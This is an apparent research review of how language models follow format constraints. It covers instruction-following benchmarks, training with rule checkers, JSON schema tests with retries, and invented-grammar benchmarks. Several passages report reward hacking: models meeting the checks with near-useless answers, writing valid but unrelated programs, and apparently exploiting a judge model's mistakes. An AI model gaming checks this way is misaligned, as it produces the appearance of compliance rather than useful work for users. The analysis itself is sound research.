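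Some leading models also give poor answers that score well on IFBench. Yoon and colleagues had three models judge answers from current frontier models, and found that the more compliant models tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation in response to one request got an average rating of 9.33 when there was no constraint. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which got 2.00 but counted as a full success on IFBench. Artificial Analysis reports only compliance for IFBench, so a score of 83% on its leaderboard doesn't show how many of the answers are useful.

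### Training for one format or a few dozen

Researchers had already used checkers to train small models for narrower purposes. In *ReFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a reward of 1 for a valid output and −1 for an invalid one. One task was to split a transcript into subtitles with at most 42 characters per line and two lines per block. The share of valid outputs rose from 21.6% to 95.0%, while the F1 score, which measures content quality, hardly changed (from 47.3 to 46.4).

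That result came from reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves, though without the correct answers. Training on separate questions produced 99.8% valid outputs, but the F1 score fell to 40.9. Supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning gave a better balance, with 75.5% valid outputs and an F1 score of 61.6. Fine-tuning alone gave a slightly higher F1 score, 63.6, but only 38.2% valid outputs.

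Yao and colleagues also trained the model to describe laboratory procedures in XDL, a programming language for chemistry. The share of valid programs rose from 13.3% to 52.6%. In one example they examined, the model had written a short, simple program that was valid but unrelated to the procedure. They didn't score the programs' content because that would have required experts, so it is unclear how many of the new valid programs were useful.

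In *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built VFF, a dataset with about 60 types of constraint, each with its own checker. They had small models answer the prompts, fine-tuned them on the answers that passed, and then used DPO to teach them to prefer passing answers to failing ones. Training started with one constraint per prompt and progressed to three.

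Training raised Llama 3 8B's score on VFF prompts with three constraints from 15.8% to 38.4%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 35.3%. But its IFEval score barely changed (68.2% to 68.5%), and its score on InfoBench, a broader test scored by a model, fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. The model had apparently learned VFF's constraints without getting much better at following others. The evidence on quality is mixed, because people and GPT-4o rated a sample of the trained model's answers higher when judging content and format together.

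### Rewarding the content as well

The obvious remedy for reward hacking is to include the quality of the answer in the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which is a model trained on preference data to score answers. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

| Checkers' reward | Reward model's score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
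| V > 0 | S > 7 | V + 1 |
| V > 0 | S ≤ 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V ≤ 0 | Any | V |

They set the threshold at 7 because that was about the average score. In the invoice example, "overdue overdue" would now presumably get 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, while a good reminder with one forbidden comma would get 2 + 1 = 3.

The new reward preserved most of Tülu's AlpacaEval score but gave up most of the gain on IFBench:

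| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The size of the bonus may be one reason. If each constraint is worth one point, the bonus for a good answer is 1.5 points higher than for a poor one, so writing well can add more to the reward than meeting the last constraint. Training with the combined reward also ran for only 1,100 steps, so the comparison isn't exact.

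Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, estimates quality without a second model. It uses the probability that the original model would have given the answer to the request alone, without the constraints. An answer such as "config" would be a very unlikely response to a request for an explanation. Before training, the original model answers each request once with its constraints and once without them. The average log-probability per token of these two answers, both calculated without the constraints, normally gives a lower and an upper bound. During training, the reward depends on where a new answer falls:

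- Below the lower bound, the answer gets only the checkers' reward.
- Between the bounds, it gets an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper bound, it gets nothing.

The upper bound is there because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded Qwen3-1.7B more for more probable answers, its answers became repetitive, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

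Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised compliance from 26.98% to 34.64%, less than half the gain from the checkers alone. But the average quality rating was 4.59, slightly higher than before training. A simpler safeguard, penalizing the model more for moving away from its original behaviour, worked less well. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised compliance only from 22.22% to 23.00%, while CALIF raised it to 28.78%.

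Another option is to write content requirements and check those too. LIFT's training tasks require documents in which each section covers certain points, and a model judge checks whether it does. Qwen2.5-7B didn't start writing very short answers when trained on these tasks. Its score rose from 42.3% to 82.2% on LIFT's own benchmark, but only from 27.0% to 27.8% on IFBench. The training therefore avoided the worst reward hacking but did little to help the model follow unfamiliar constraints.

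*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) likewise combined code with a model judge. Code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks requirements such as style and content. Each check gives a score of 1 only if the answer meets every constraint of that kind, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Training with this reward raised the IFEval score of a version of Tülu 3 that had previously received only supervised fine-tuning from 68.4% to 84.5%. With only the code checks, the score rose to 74.7%.

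Peng and colleagues' model also improved on AlpacaEval, from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' model got worse. But preference training had already greatly improved the AlpacaEval score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model, so it had further to fall. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in Peng and colleagues' own test, well above the model they trained. Peng and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a judge would have prevented the loss in a model that already gave good answers.

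The judge also needed eight GPUs of its own and took up about 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate it that needed only one GPU, and a model trained with this smaller judge scored 80.0% on IFEval. A model can hack a judge too. Rewards rose faster when the judge was the only source of reward than when code was, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

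## A schema with a regular expression in the prompt, tested on nine models in 2026

Software usually needs a data object that fits a schema, and many developers get one by putting the schema in the prompt, checking the reply and asking again if it doesn't fit. Verma tested this method on nine models in August 2026, with a schema that contained a regular expression, length limits and lists of allowed values. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the schema in 3.5% of its attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 66.1%, mostly by putting its JSON in a code fence.

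### The task and the schema

Each run started with a question from one of two public datasets. HotpotQA has general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' finances. The model worked through the question in three steps, and each step required its own JSON object:

1. Identify two to five entities in the question, such as people or places, and give each one a type and an identifier.
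2. Gather two to eight facts about those entities and add a note on how well they cover the question.
3. Answer the question, list the entities that support the answer, and state a level of confidence.

The schema had four main kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Identifiers must match `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$` |
| Length | The coverage note must have 20 to 250 characters |
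| Allowed values | An entity is a person, place, organization, concept or other |
| Agreement between fields | The stated number of facts must equal the number listed |

The prompt included the schema, asked for JSON only and prohibited code fences. Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, checked each reply. If a reply failed, the software added it to the conversation along with the error message and asked again, up to three more times. A run ended early if all four attempts at a step failed.

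The five OpenAI models were the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and three from the GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as fast and affordable. The four Anthropic models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Together the nine models made 3,997 attempts in 973 runs, and 1,126 of the attempts failed.

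### A faithful identifier that breaks the pattern

A GPT-5.6 model gave the identifier `888_7th_avenue` to an entity whose name was a street address. The pattern requires a lowercase letter followed by 2 to 30 lowercase letters, digits or underscores. The identifier fails only because its first character is a digit.

The prompt also described the identifier in words, as lowercase "snake_case" (words joined by underscores). With `888_7th_avenue`, the model followed that description but missed the one requirement that appeared only in the regex.

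To match the regex, the model would have had to add something that isn't in the name. Both `building_888_7th_avenue` and `address_888_7th_avenue` pass, and the task gives no reason to prefer either. Two valid replies could give the same building different identifiers, which would cause trouble for any program that looks up entities by identifier.

### Three measures of success

The table shows the results with the original schema. The first-attempt rates come from adding up Verma's counts for the three steps.

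| Model | First attempts that passed | All attempts that failed | Runs completed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3% | 3.5% | 82 of 82 | Pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.7% | 4.1% | 85 of 85 | Pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 4.9% | 84 of 84 | Length |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.4% | 5.3% | 84 of 84 | Pattern |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% | 13.6% | 69 of 70 | Pattern |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 15.7% | 50 of 50 | Length |
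| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 16.0% | 70 of 70 | Copying the schema |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.0% | 21.4% | 82 of 82 | Code fence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 66.1% | 142 of 166 | Code fence |

Across all 973 runs, including 200 more with altered schemas, 75.7% of first attempts passed, 28.2% of all attempts failed, and 948 runs (97.4%) were completed.

The first-attempt rate shows how well the prompt works on its own. It is the figure to compare with benchmark scores that don't allow retries.

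The failure rate per attempt shows how much of the output the software had to throw away, so it matters for cost. But it is a poor measure of compliance, because every failure adds another attempt to the total. A model that failed every first attempt and passed every second one would have a failure rate of 50%. Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts, but a third of all its attempts passed.

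A run counted as completed if it ended with three valid objects. Haiku completed 85.5% of its runs but made 9.4 attempts for each completed run, while a model that never failed would need three. A completed run can still contain a wrong answer, since Verma didn't check the content.

A model with a good first-attempt success rate can still need retries in many runs. In 70 runs, GPT-4o failed its first attempt at the first step 11 times and at the last step 29 times. These failures affected between 29 and 40 runs, so without retries it would have completed 43% to 59% of the 70.

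The overall failure rate of 28.2% is a poor measure of how a typical model performs, because Haiku alone produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the rate is 9.3%. The top four models are too close to rank. Sol's failure rate of 3.5% is based on nine failures, and its 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.7% overlaps Opus's interval of 2.7% to 7.4%.

The gap between the older and newer OpenAI models is probably wider than the table suggests. GPT-4o's figures cover only HotpotQA, while those for the GPT-5.6 models also include FinanceBench, where they failed more often. On HotpotQA alone, the GPT-5.6 models failed 1.9% to 3.6% of attempts, compared with GPT-4o's 16.0%. (The settings also differed. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely next token, but the GPT-5.6 models don't accept that setting.)

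### What went wrong

| Failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Wrong length | 263 | 23.4% |
| Pattern not matched | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema copied instead of filled in | 38 | 3.4% |
| Text before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

A program gave each failed attempt one of these labels. To test the program, Verma labelled 100 failures by hand without seeing its labels, and agreed with it on 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma couldn't confirm by eye that a text was over its limit, and a validator counts to 250 more reliably than a person does. Verma also wrote the program and was the only labeller, so an independent check would be useful.

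Of the failed replies, 681 (60.5%) began with a code fence, and these came from only two of the nine models. Haiku produced 640 and Sonnet 5 produced the other 41.

GPT-4o accounted for most of the schema copying. In 29 of its 70 first attempts at the last step, it returned an object laid out like the schema, with keywords such as `properties` and `required`, instead of an object containing an answer. None of the GPT-5.6 models did this.

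Only one reply was unreadable as JSON. It was empty, apparently because Sonnet 5 had used up its output limit before writing anything. Other evidence suggests that current models reliably write valid JSON. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, every model wrote readable JSON every time, even with five or more levels of nested braces. The same models often mishandled Python's triple quotation marks, which look the same at the start and end of a string.

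Models with similar failure rates can need different fixes. GPT-4o mini, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all failed about 15% of attempts, but the most common problem was pattern errors for GPT-4o mini, length errors for Sonnet 4.6 and schema copying for GPT-4o. The mix of failures also depends on the task. Sonnet 5 failed about 21% of attempts on both datasets, but code fences made up 81% of its failures on HotpotQA and 25% on FinanceBench.

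### What a code fence hides

Fences can be removed with a few lines of code, but when Verma removed them from the 681 fenced replies, only 48.0% of the replies were valid. Nearly all of the rest broke a length limit.

Without the fence, 90% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies were valid, compared with 45% of Haiku's. Haiku had the most trouble with the second step, which includes the 250-character note. Removing the fence made 144 of its 166 first attempts valid at the first step but only 21 of 166 at the second. Under loose scoring, Haiku's overall first-attempt rate would rise from 0% to 55%.

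A fence also gets in the way of retries, because the validator can't read past it. The error message reports unreadable JSON and leaves out any other problem. Of Haiku's 24 failed runs, 23 went like this:

1. The model writes a fenced reply with a field that is too long. The error message mentions only unreadable JSON.
2. The next reply still has the fence and the long field, and the model gets the same kind of message.
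3. The model drops the fence. The validator can now read the reply, and its message finally mentions the length.
4. The field is still too long, and the model has no attempts left.

Verma suggests removing the fence before validation so that the first message names the real problem, but did not test this.

Hidden errors can also make a better prompt look worse. Verma tried two other prompts on Haiku, one with a sterner ban on fences and one with examples of a right and a wrong reply. With the examples, the share of attempts with a fence fell from 49.0% to 25.0%. The rate of length failures, including those hidden inside fences, barely changed, from 37.8% with the original prompt to 36.9%. But the share labelled as length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7% because fences hid fewer of them, which could be misread as Haiku writing longer replies. These tests were small and didn't use matched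 sets of questions, so they don't establish which prompt is best.

### How much a ban on fences helps

Mentioning fences in the prompt may be enough for some models. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve school mathematics problems and reply in JSON. Their short, basic prompt did not forbid fences. GPT-4o and the small model Gemma 2 9B put every reply in a fence, so none was valid, although 95.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 88.4% of Gemma's were correct. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly revise the prompt based on its failures, after which 95.2% of GPT-4o's replies were both valid and correct.

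Verma's prompt banned fences from the start, and none of GPT-4o's 40 failures in those tests involved one. The tasks were different, but both results suggest that GPT-4o uses fences by default and stops when told to.

Haiku used code fences on every first attempt despite the ban. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a smaller model into a mobile app, reports a similar problem. The model put most of its early replies in fences, and still did so about 20–30% of the time after a ban. The paper attributes this to training data, in which fences around code are very common. The model also sometimes translated the names of JSON fields along with the content, writing "palabra" instead of "word", which would break any program that looks for a field called "word".

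### A length limit inside a regex

The identifier pattern limits length as well as characters, allowing up to 30 characters after the first letter, so an identifier can have at most 31. For example, `federal_reserve_bank_of_new_york` starts with a letter and uses only permitted characters, but it fails because it has 32. The validator reports a pattern failure, as it does for `888_7th_avenue`. If the schema had a separate maximum length, the validator would report this as a length failure.

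A developer who sees only "pattern failure" might try to fix both cases by allowing more characters. Verma tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with the pattern `^[a-zA-Z0-9][a-zA-Z0-9_\-]{2,30}$`, which also permits capitals, hyphens and a digit at the start:

| Problem with the identifier | Original pattern | Looser pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a digit | 4 | 0 |
| Too long | 4 | 10 |
| Contains an unusual Unicode character | 0 | 1 |
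| Total | 8 | 11 |

The looser pattern would accept `888_7th_avenue`, and identifiers that start with a digit no longer caused failures, but long identifiers still did. The rise from 4 to 10 may be chance, because the models generated new replies for the second test and few replies failed in either test.

Verma tested the length limits more cleanly by checking the same replies against two schemas. Sonnet 4.6 had failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because a text was too long. Most of these texts were only slightly over the limit. The coverage notes that failed had 251 to 315 characters, against a limit of 250. When Verma raised the limits to between 800 and 1,200 characters and rechecked the stored replies, all 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

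Sonnet's score depended heavily on the character limit Verma chose. With a limit of 350, the model would have scored as much more compliant. An extra character does matter when the limit reflects a real constraint, such as the width of a database column.

### Whether error messages help

Retries fixed 679 of the 704 failed first attempts. GPT-4o and all three GPT-5.6 models fixed every failure on the second attempt.

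GPT-4o failed 29 of 70 first attempts at the last step, then passed all 29 retries. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain this, because the model ran at temperature 0, where sending the same prompt again would mostly have produced the same reply. Something in the longer retry prompt changed what it wrote. But that prompt contained both the failed reply and the error message, and Verma never tested a retry without them, so a bare "that was invalid, try again" might have worked as well.

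Haiku's retries are weak evidence that specific messages help. It passed 51% of its second attempts, when the message had mentioned only unreadable JSON, and 39% of its third. All the failed third attempts failed on length and had no fence, so the next message always named the length problem. Haiku then passed 120 of 144 fourth attempts (83%).

A specific error message doesn't always work, though. GPT-4o mini failed to complete only one run, which ended with three consecutive attempts that broke the identifier pattern, even though the error messages named it. The errors were in the list of supporting entities, the only place where the validator enforced a rule that the original prompt didn't state.

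Experiments on harder tasks give less reason to trust error messages. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, included the comparison that Verma's tests lack. They had two models write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, with four tries per theorem:

| What the prompt contained | Qwen3.6-27B (167 theorems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 theorems) |
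|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 45 | 34 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |

Showing Qwen its failed proof made its results worse. Adding the error message made up for most of that harm, but starting afresh worked at least as well. The error message didn't help DeepSeek's model at all. When shown only its failed proof, DeepSeek's model copied it in 61% of its tries.

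Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, also found no clear benefit from giving GPT-5.4 mini a record of its failed attempt to fix a bug in a Python program. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of its 181 failures. Adding some form of record raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

These results may not apply to schemas, because a failed proof can rest on the wrong idea, and the model should then abandon it. A JSON object with one field that is too long is mostly right, so copying everything except that field is a good strategy.

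The content of an error message may matter more than its presence. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had models plan moves in 50 small text games while a program rejected impossible commands. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games when the message identified only the invalid command. Details of the rejected command raised this to 18, while a list of commands that would have been allowed raised it to 36. Writing the same information as prose instead of JSON made almost no difference (35 wins).

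By analogy, a message about `888_7th_avenue` might work better if it suggested `building_888_7th_avenue` instead of only repeating the regex. Suggesting a valid value is easy for a list of allowed values but harder for a pattern, since a program would have to generate a sensible example.

### Familiar and unfamiliar formats

JSON is common in training data, so models may do well with it partly because it is familiar. A benchmark from March 2026 tested 11 models on more than 2,400 prompts based on business uses, including customer support and coding agents. Some prompts asked for the answer to a multiple-choice question in a particular format. One format was `\boxed{A}`, typesetting code that often appears in training data around answers to mathematics problems. Another was `\boxed[A]`, which differs only in its brackets.

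GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct had the highest formatting scores of the 11 models. Both used curly brackets correctly every time, but with square brackets their success rates fell to 53% and 73%. The square-bracket rule is no harder to understand, and the prompt included an example. Presumably the models had produced the familiar curly brackets so often in training that they defaulted to them, much as Haiku kept adding its fences.

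## Writing in a grammar the model has never seen

A newly invented grammar gives a model less chance to rely on patterns learned in training than JSON does, because the model has only just read the rules. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on invented context-free grammars (CFGs) in RoboGrid, a simulated world where programs steer a robot around a grid. When the models had to translate instructions into code, even the best one broke the grammar almost a third of the time.

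### A new language for a robot

The robot has a position, a direction and an inventory of objects. It can move, turn and pick things up, and a program can repeat commands or make them depend on what the robot is holding. The prompt contains the full grammar of the language. Here is a simplified part of one:

```
program: stmt+
stmt: action | loop
action: DO TURN SIDE END
loop: LOOP INT TIMES "[" stmt+ "]"

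DO: "exec"     END: "end"
LOOP: "loop"   TIMES: "times"
TURN: "turn"   SIDE: "left" | "right"
```

The plus sign and the vertical bar mean the same as in a regex, and INT stands for any whole number. The other names in capitals stand for the words in quotation marks at the bottom. Loops can contain loops, because a loop contains statements and a loop is itself a statement. This program is valid:

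```
loop 3 times [
  loop 2 times [
    exec turn left end
  ]
]
```

The robot makes six left turns of 90 degrees and ends up facing the opposite way. In the version that Li and colleagues call "Alien", meaningless tokens replace the keywords, so the same program might look like this:

```
v_takv 3 v_gqge [
  v_takv 2 v_gqge [
    v_qnuc v_mipo v_resu v_ojrp
  ]
]
```

There were three tasks, with 200 test items each:

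- **Judging:** decide whether a program is valid. Guessing gets about half of these right.
- **Reaching a goal:** write any program that takes the robot from a starting state to a target state.
- **Translating:** turn an instruction such as "Repeat 3 times: [Repeat 2 times: [Turn left.]]" into code.

### Three scores, each stricter than the last

For translation, the benchmark compares each output with a reference program. Let yᵢ be the model's program for item i, rᵢ the reference, s the robot's starting state and N the number of items. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

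- Parses: (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ obeys the grammar]
- Right effect: (1/N) Σ 1[run(yᵢ, s) = run(rᵢ, s)], where run gives the robot's final state
- Same structure: (1/N) Σ 1[tree(yᵢ) = tree(rᵢ)], where tree gives the program's abstract syntax tree, a record of which parts sit inside which

A program that doesn't parse can't run, and two programs with the same tree do the same thing, so each score is at most as high as the one before it. Suppose the reference is the program with six left turns:

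| Output | Parses | Right effect | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference program itself | yes | yes | yes |
| `loop 6 times [ exec turn left end ]` | yes | yes | no |
| `loop 5 times [ exec turn left end ]` | yes | no | no |
| `loop 6 times exec turn left end` | no | no | no |

Li and colleagues also calculate conditional scores by dividing the effect or structure score by the share of programs that parse. In this example, 3/4 of the programs parse and 1/4 have the same structure, so the conditional structure score is 1/3.

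### Results with up to ten levels of nesting

In the main experiment, the keywords were meaningless tokens, the programs had up to ten levels of nesting, and the prompt asked the models to reason before answering. These are the results for seven of the ten models, in percent:

| Model | Judging: correct | Goal: parses | Goal: right effect | Translation: parses | Translation: right effect | Translation: same structure |
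|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.0 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

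Every model in the table wrote valid programs more often for goals than for instructions, probably because a goal lets the model choose a simple program. In one example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and must finish at (0, 46) facing west. Walking 46 steps and turning left is enough, with no nesting. A translation has to reproduce all the nesting in the instruction.

MiniMax M2.1 was worse at judging programs than random guessing, yet 91.5% of the programs it wrote for given goals were valid. As with regexes, producing one valid string can be easier than judging any given string. Qwen3-235B was the best of the ten models at judging programs, but only 40.0% of its translations parsed.

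DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini are effectively tied on how many translations parsed. They differ by seven programs out of 200, and a score near 65% on 200 items has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Their gap on structure, 79 programs against 12, is far too large to be chance. The conditional structure score is 39.5/68.5 = 57.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.0/65.0 = 9.2% for GPT-5-mini.

Conditional scores can mislead when few programs parse. Qwen3-32B has a conditional effect score of 100% on translation, but only one of its 200 programs parsed, and that one happened to work.

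GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini on every task, except that it matched slightly more structures. This may be due to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much OpenAI's models reason before they answer. Li and colleagues don't report which setting they used, so these scores are weak evidence about what GPT-5.2 can do at its best.

Some invalid programs matched the meaning of the instruction but got the notation wrong. One model wrote `DO MOVE forward 5 END`, using the names of the grammar's rules, instead of `do move forward 5 stop`. Another copied "3 times 2" from the instruction instead of writing `3 * 2`. Other programs lacked a closing bracket, or put the markers for a single action around a whole condition. Among the programs that parsed, some swapped "and" with "or", and some left out the last action after a complicated nested block.

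### Whether identical structure is too strict

Of GPT-5-mini's 200 translations, 121 had the right effect, but 109 of those failed only because their structure differed from the reference. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's low structure score as a "severe semantic collapse".

Programs with different structures can have the same meaning. One instruction was to repeat an action ((4 times 4) plus 3) times, and a model wrote `19` instead of `((4 * 4) + 3)`. The two programs will always do the same thing, but the shorter one fails the structure test. A program also fails if it omits redundant brackets from a chain of conditions joined by "and". A model that habitually simplified arithmetic would get scores like GPT-5-mini's, though Li and colleagues don't count how often each kind of mismatch occurred.

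The prompt asked for the program's hierarchy to match the nesting of the instruction exactly, so the structure score is a reasonable measure of whether the model followed that request, even if it is too strict as a measure of meaning.

The effect score is too lenient because it depends only on where the robot ends up after one run. In one of the sample programs, the innermost condition is inside a loop that runs zero times, so a model could write anything valid there without changing the result. Two left turns also have the same final effect as six.

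The share of translations with the right meaning must lie between the two scores: 39.5% to 60.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.0% to 60.5% for GPT-5-mini and 10.0% to 16.0% for GPT-5.2. So GPT-5.2's translations were mostly wrong even at the top of its range, while GPT-5-mini's might have been almost as good as DeepSeek's. Running both programs from many starting states, with different objects in the inventory, would narrow these ranges.

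### What nesting depth does

Li and colleagues varied the maximum depth for one model, Mimo-V2-flash, on the translation task:

| Maximum depth | Parses | Same structure | Same structure, among programs that parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 39.0% | 93% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 9.0% | 42% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

The decline is steep, but nesting can't be the only problem, because more than half of the programs failed to parse even at depth 2.

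Length is probably part of the explanation too. The generator builds a program by choosing an action, a loop or a condition at each point, and the maximum depth limits only the nesting. A higher limit therefore allows much longer programs, which give the model more chances to make a mistake. At depth 2, 7% of the programs that parsed had the wrong structure. If programs at depth 10 were ten times as long, and each tenth had the same independent 7% chance of a mismatch, 48% would match the reference, close to the measured 42%.

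Another experiment also suggests that length may contribute to the failures. When every condition had an "otherwise" branch, which adds code without raising the depth limit, the share of programs that parsed fell from 21.5% to 13.0%. It is similarly unclear how much depth and length each contribute to failures on the nested plain-language rules in LexInstructEval.

Reasoning before answering raised the share of Mimo's programs that parsed at depth 2 from 9.5% to 42.0%. Worked examples didn't help. At depth 10, 21.0% of programs parsed with five examples in the prompt and 21.5% with none.

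### Whether the models rely on familiar words

Li and colleagues conclude that models depend on familiar keywords to guess what a program does, "rather than pure symbolic induction". Their evidence is a comparison on Mimo-V2-flash at depth 10:

| Keywords | Parses | Right effect | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless tokens | 21.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary words | 24.5% | 21.5% | 10.5% |

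This is weak support for the claim. If each version had 200 items, as in the main experiment, the version with ordinary words produced six more programs that parsed, eight more with the right effect and three more with the right structure. Differences this small could easily be chance. The main experiment can't settle the question, because all ten models saw only meaningless tokens.

The prompt with meaningless tokens also still contains some familiar words. Its grammar has lines such as `LOOP: "v_takv"`, which show that this token starts a loop. Numbers, brackets and object names stay the same as well. Without such clues the translation task would be impossible, because nothing else indicates which token means "turn".

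Stronger evidence comes from a test of running programs instead of writing them. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of its variables. In one version, letters from a rare ancient script replaced the usual symbols. In another, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. The table gives the share of correct answers with one of the two sets of rules they tried:

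| Model and programs | Usual symbols | Rare letters | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, short | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, long | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long | 69% | 49% | 26% |

The short programs had a median of 19 lines, and the long ones, which were randomly generated, had a median of 794. Unfamiliar symbols hurt performance slightly on short programs but a lot on long ones. Some of the drop on long programs could be due to length, because the rare letters roughly doubled their token count. Swapped meanings usually hurt performance more than unfamiliar symbols did, presumably because the model had to override the symbols' usual meanings as well as learn new ones.

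The order can differ for weaker models. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested smaller open models on programs written by people. Unfamiliar symbols lowered median accuracy by 32 percentage points, and swapped symbols lowered it by 19. Both studies found larger effects than RoboGrid did, so models probably do rely on familiar symbols, although RoboGrid's own comparison doesn't establish this.

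### Harder classes of language

ChomskyBench, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, varies the type of language rather than the depth of nesting. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. A regular language needs only a fixed number of states. A context-free language also needs a stack, which lets the machine match each closing bracket with the latest open one. A context-sensitive language, such as equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, needs working memory as large as the input. The hardest class needs unlimited memory.

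The benchmark has 115 tasks. In one, the model gets the rules of a machine that recognizes palindromes and must work out what it does with the string abba, reporting the number of steps, the final state and two counts of marks. An answer scores only if every part is right. Here are the results for five of the 12 models, and the average of all 12:

| Model | Regular | Context-free, one possible move at a time | Context-free, several possible moves | Context-sensitive | Unlimited memory |
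|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 21% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 21% | 19% | 14% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 21% | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 7% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6% | 18% | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| Average of 12 | 22% | 13% | 16% | 10% | 11% |

On average, accuracy falls from regular to context-free to context-sensitive languages. Individual models don't fit this pattern, although the paper calls performance "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy. GPT-5 did better on context-sensitive tasks than on either context-free group, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks, which should be the easiest. Each class has fewer than 30 tasks, so one task changes a score by at least three points.

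With retries, DeepSeek's results depart even further from the hierarchy's order of difficulty. When a task counted as solved if any of 32 tries was correct, DeepSeek solved 44.4% of the context-sensitive tasks but only 13.6% of the regular ones.

The palindrome task also has a fault. Its printed rules give two different moves for the same state and letter, and a comment in the checking code leaves the choice to "context". A model could follow the printed rules carefully and still arrive at a different number of steps than the checker does. If other tasks have similar faults, the low scores are partly due to errors in the benchmark.

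The size of a grammar matters as well as its class. In *RELIC*, where models judged strings against random context-free grammars, o3 was right 70.4% of the time, and every model fell to about chance as grammars approached 500 rules. RoboGrid's grammars are far smaller, and the best models judging its strings were right about 90% of the time. *RELIC* also found that the amount models wrote before answering peaked early and then fell as strings got longer, when it should have grown quickly. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, moved from working through the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length.

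### Newer models

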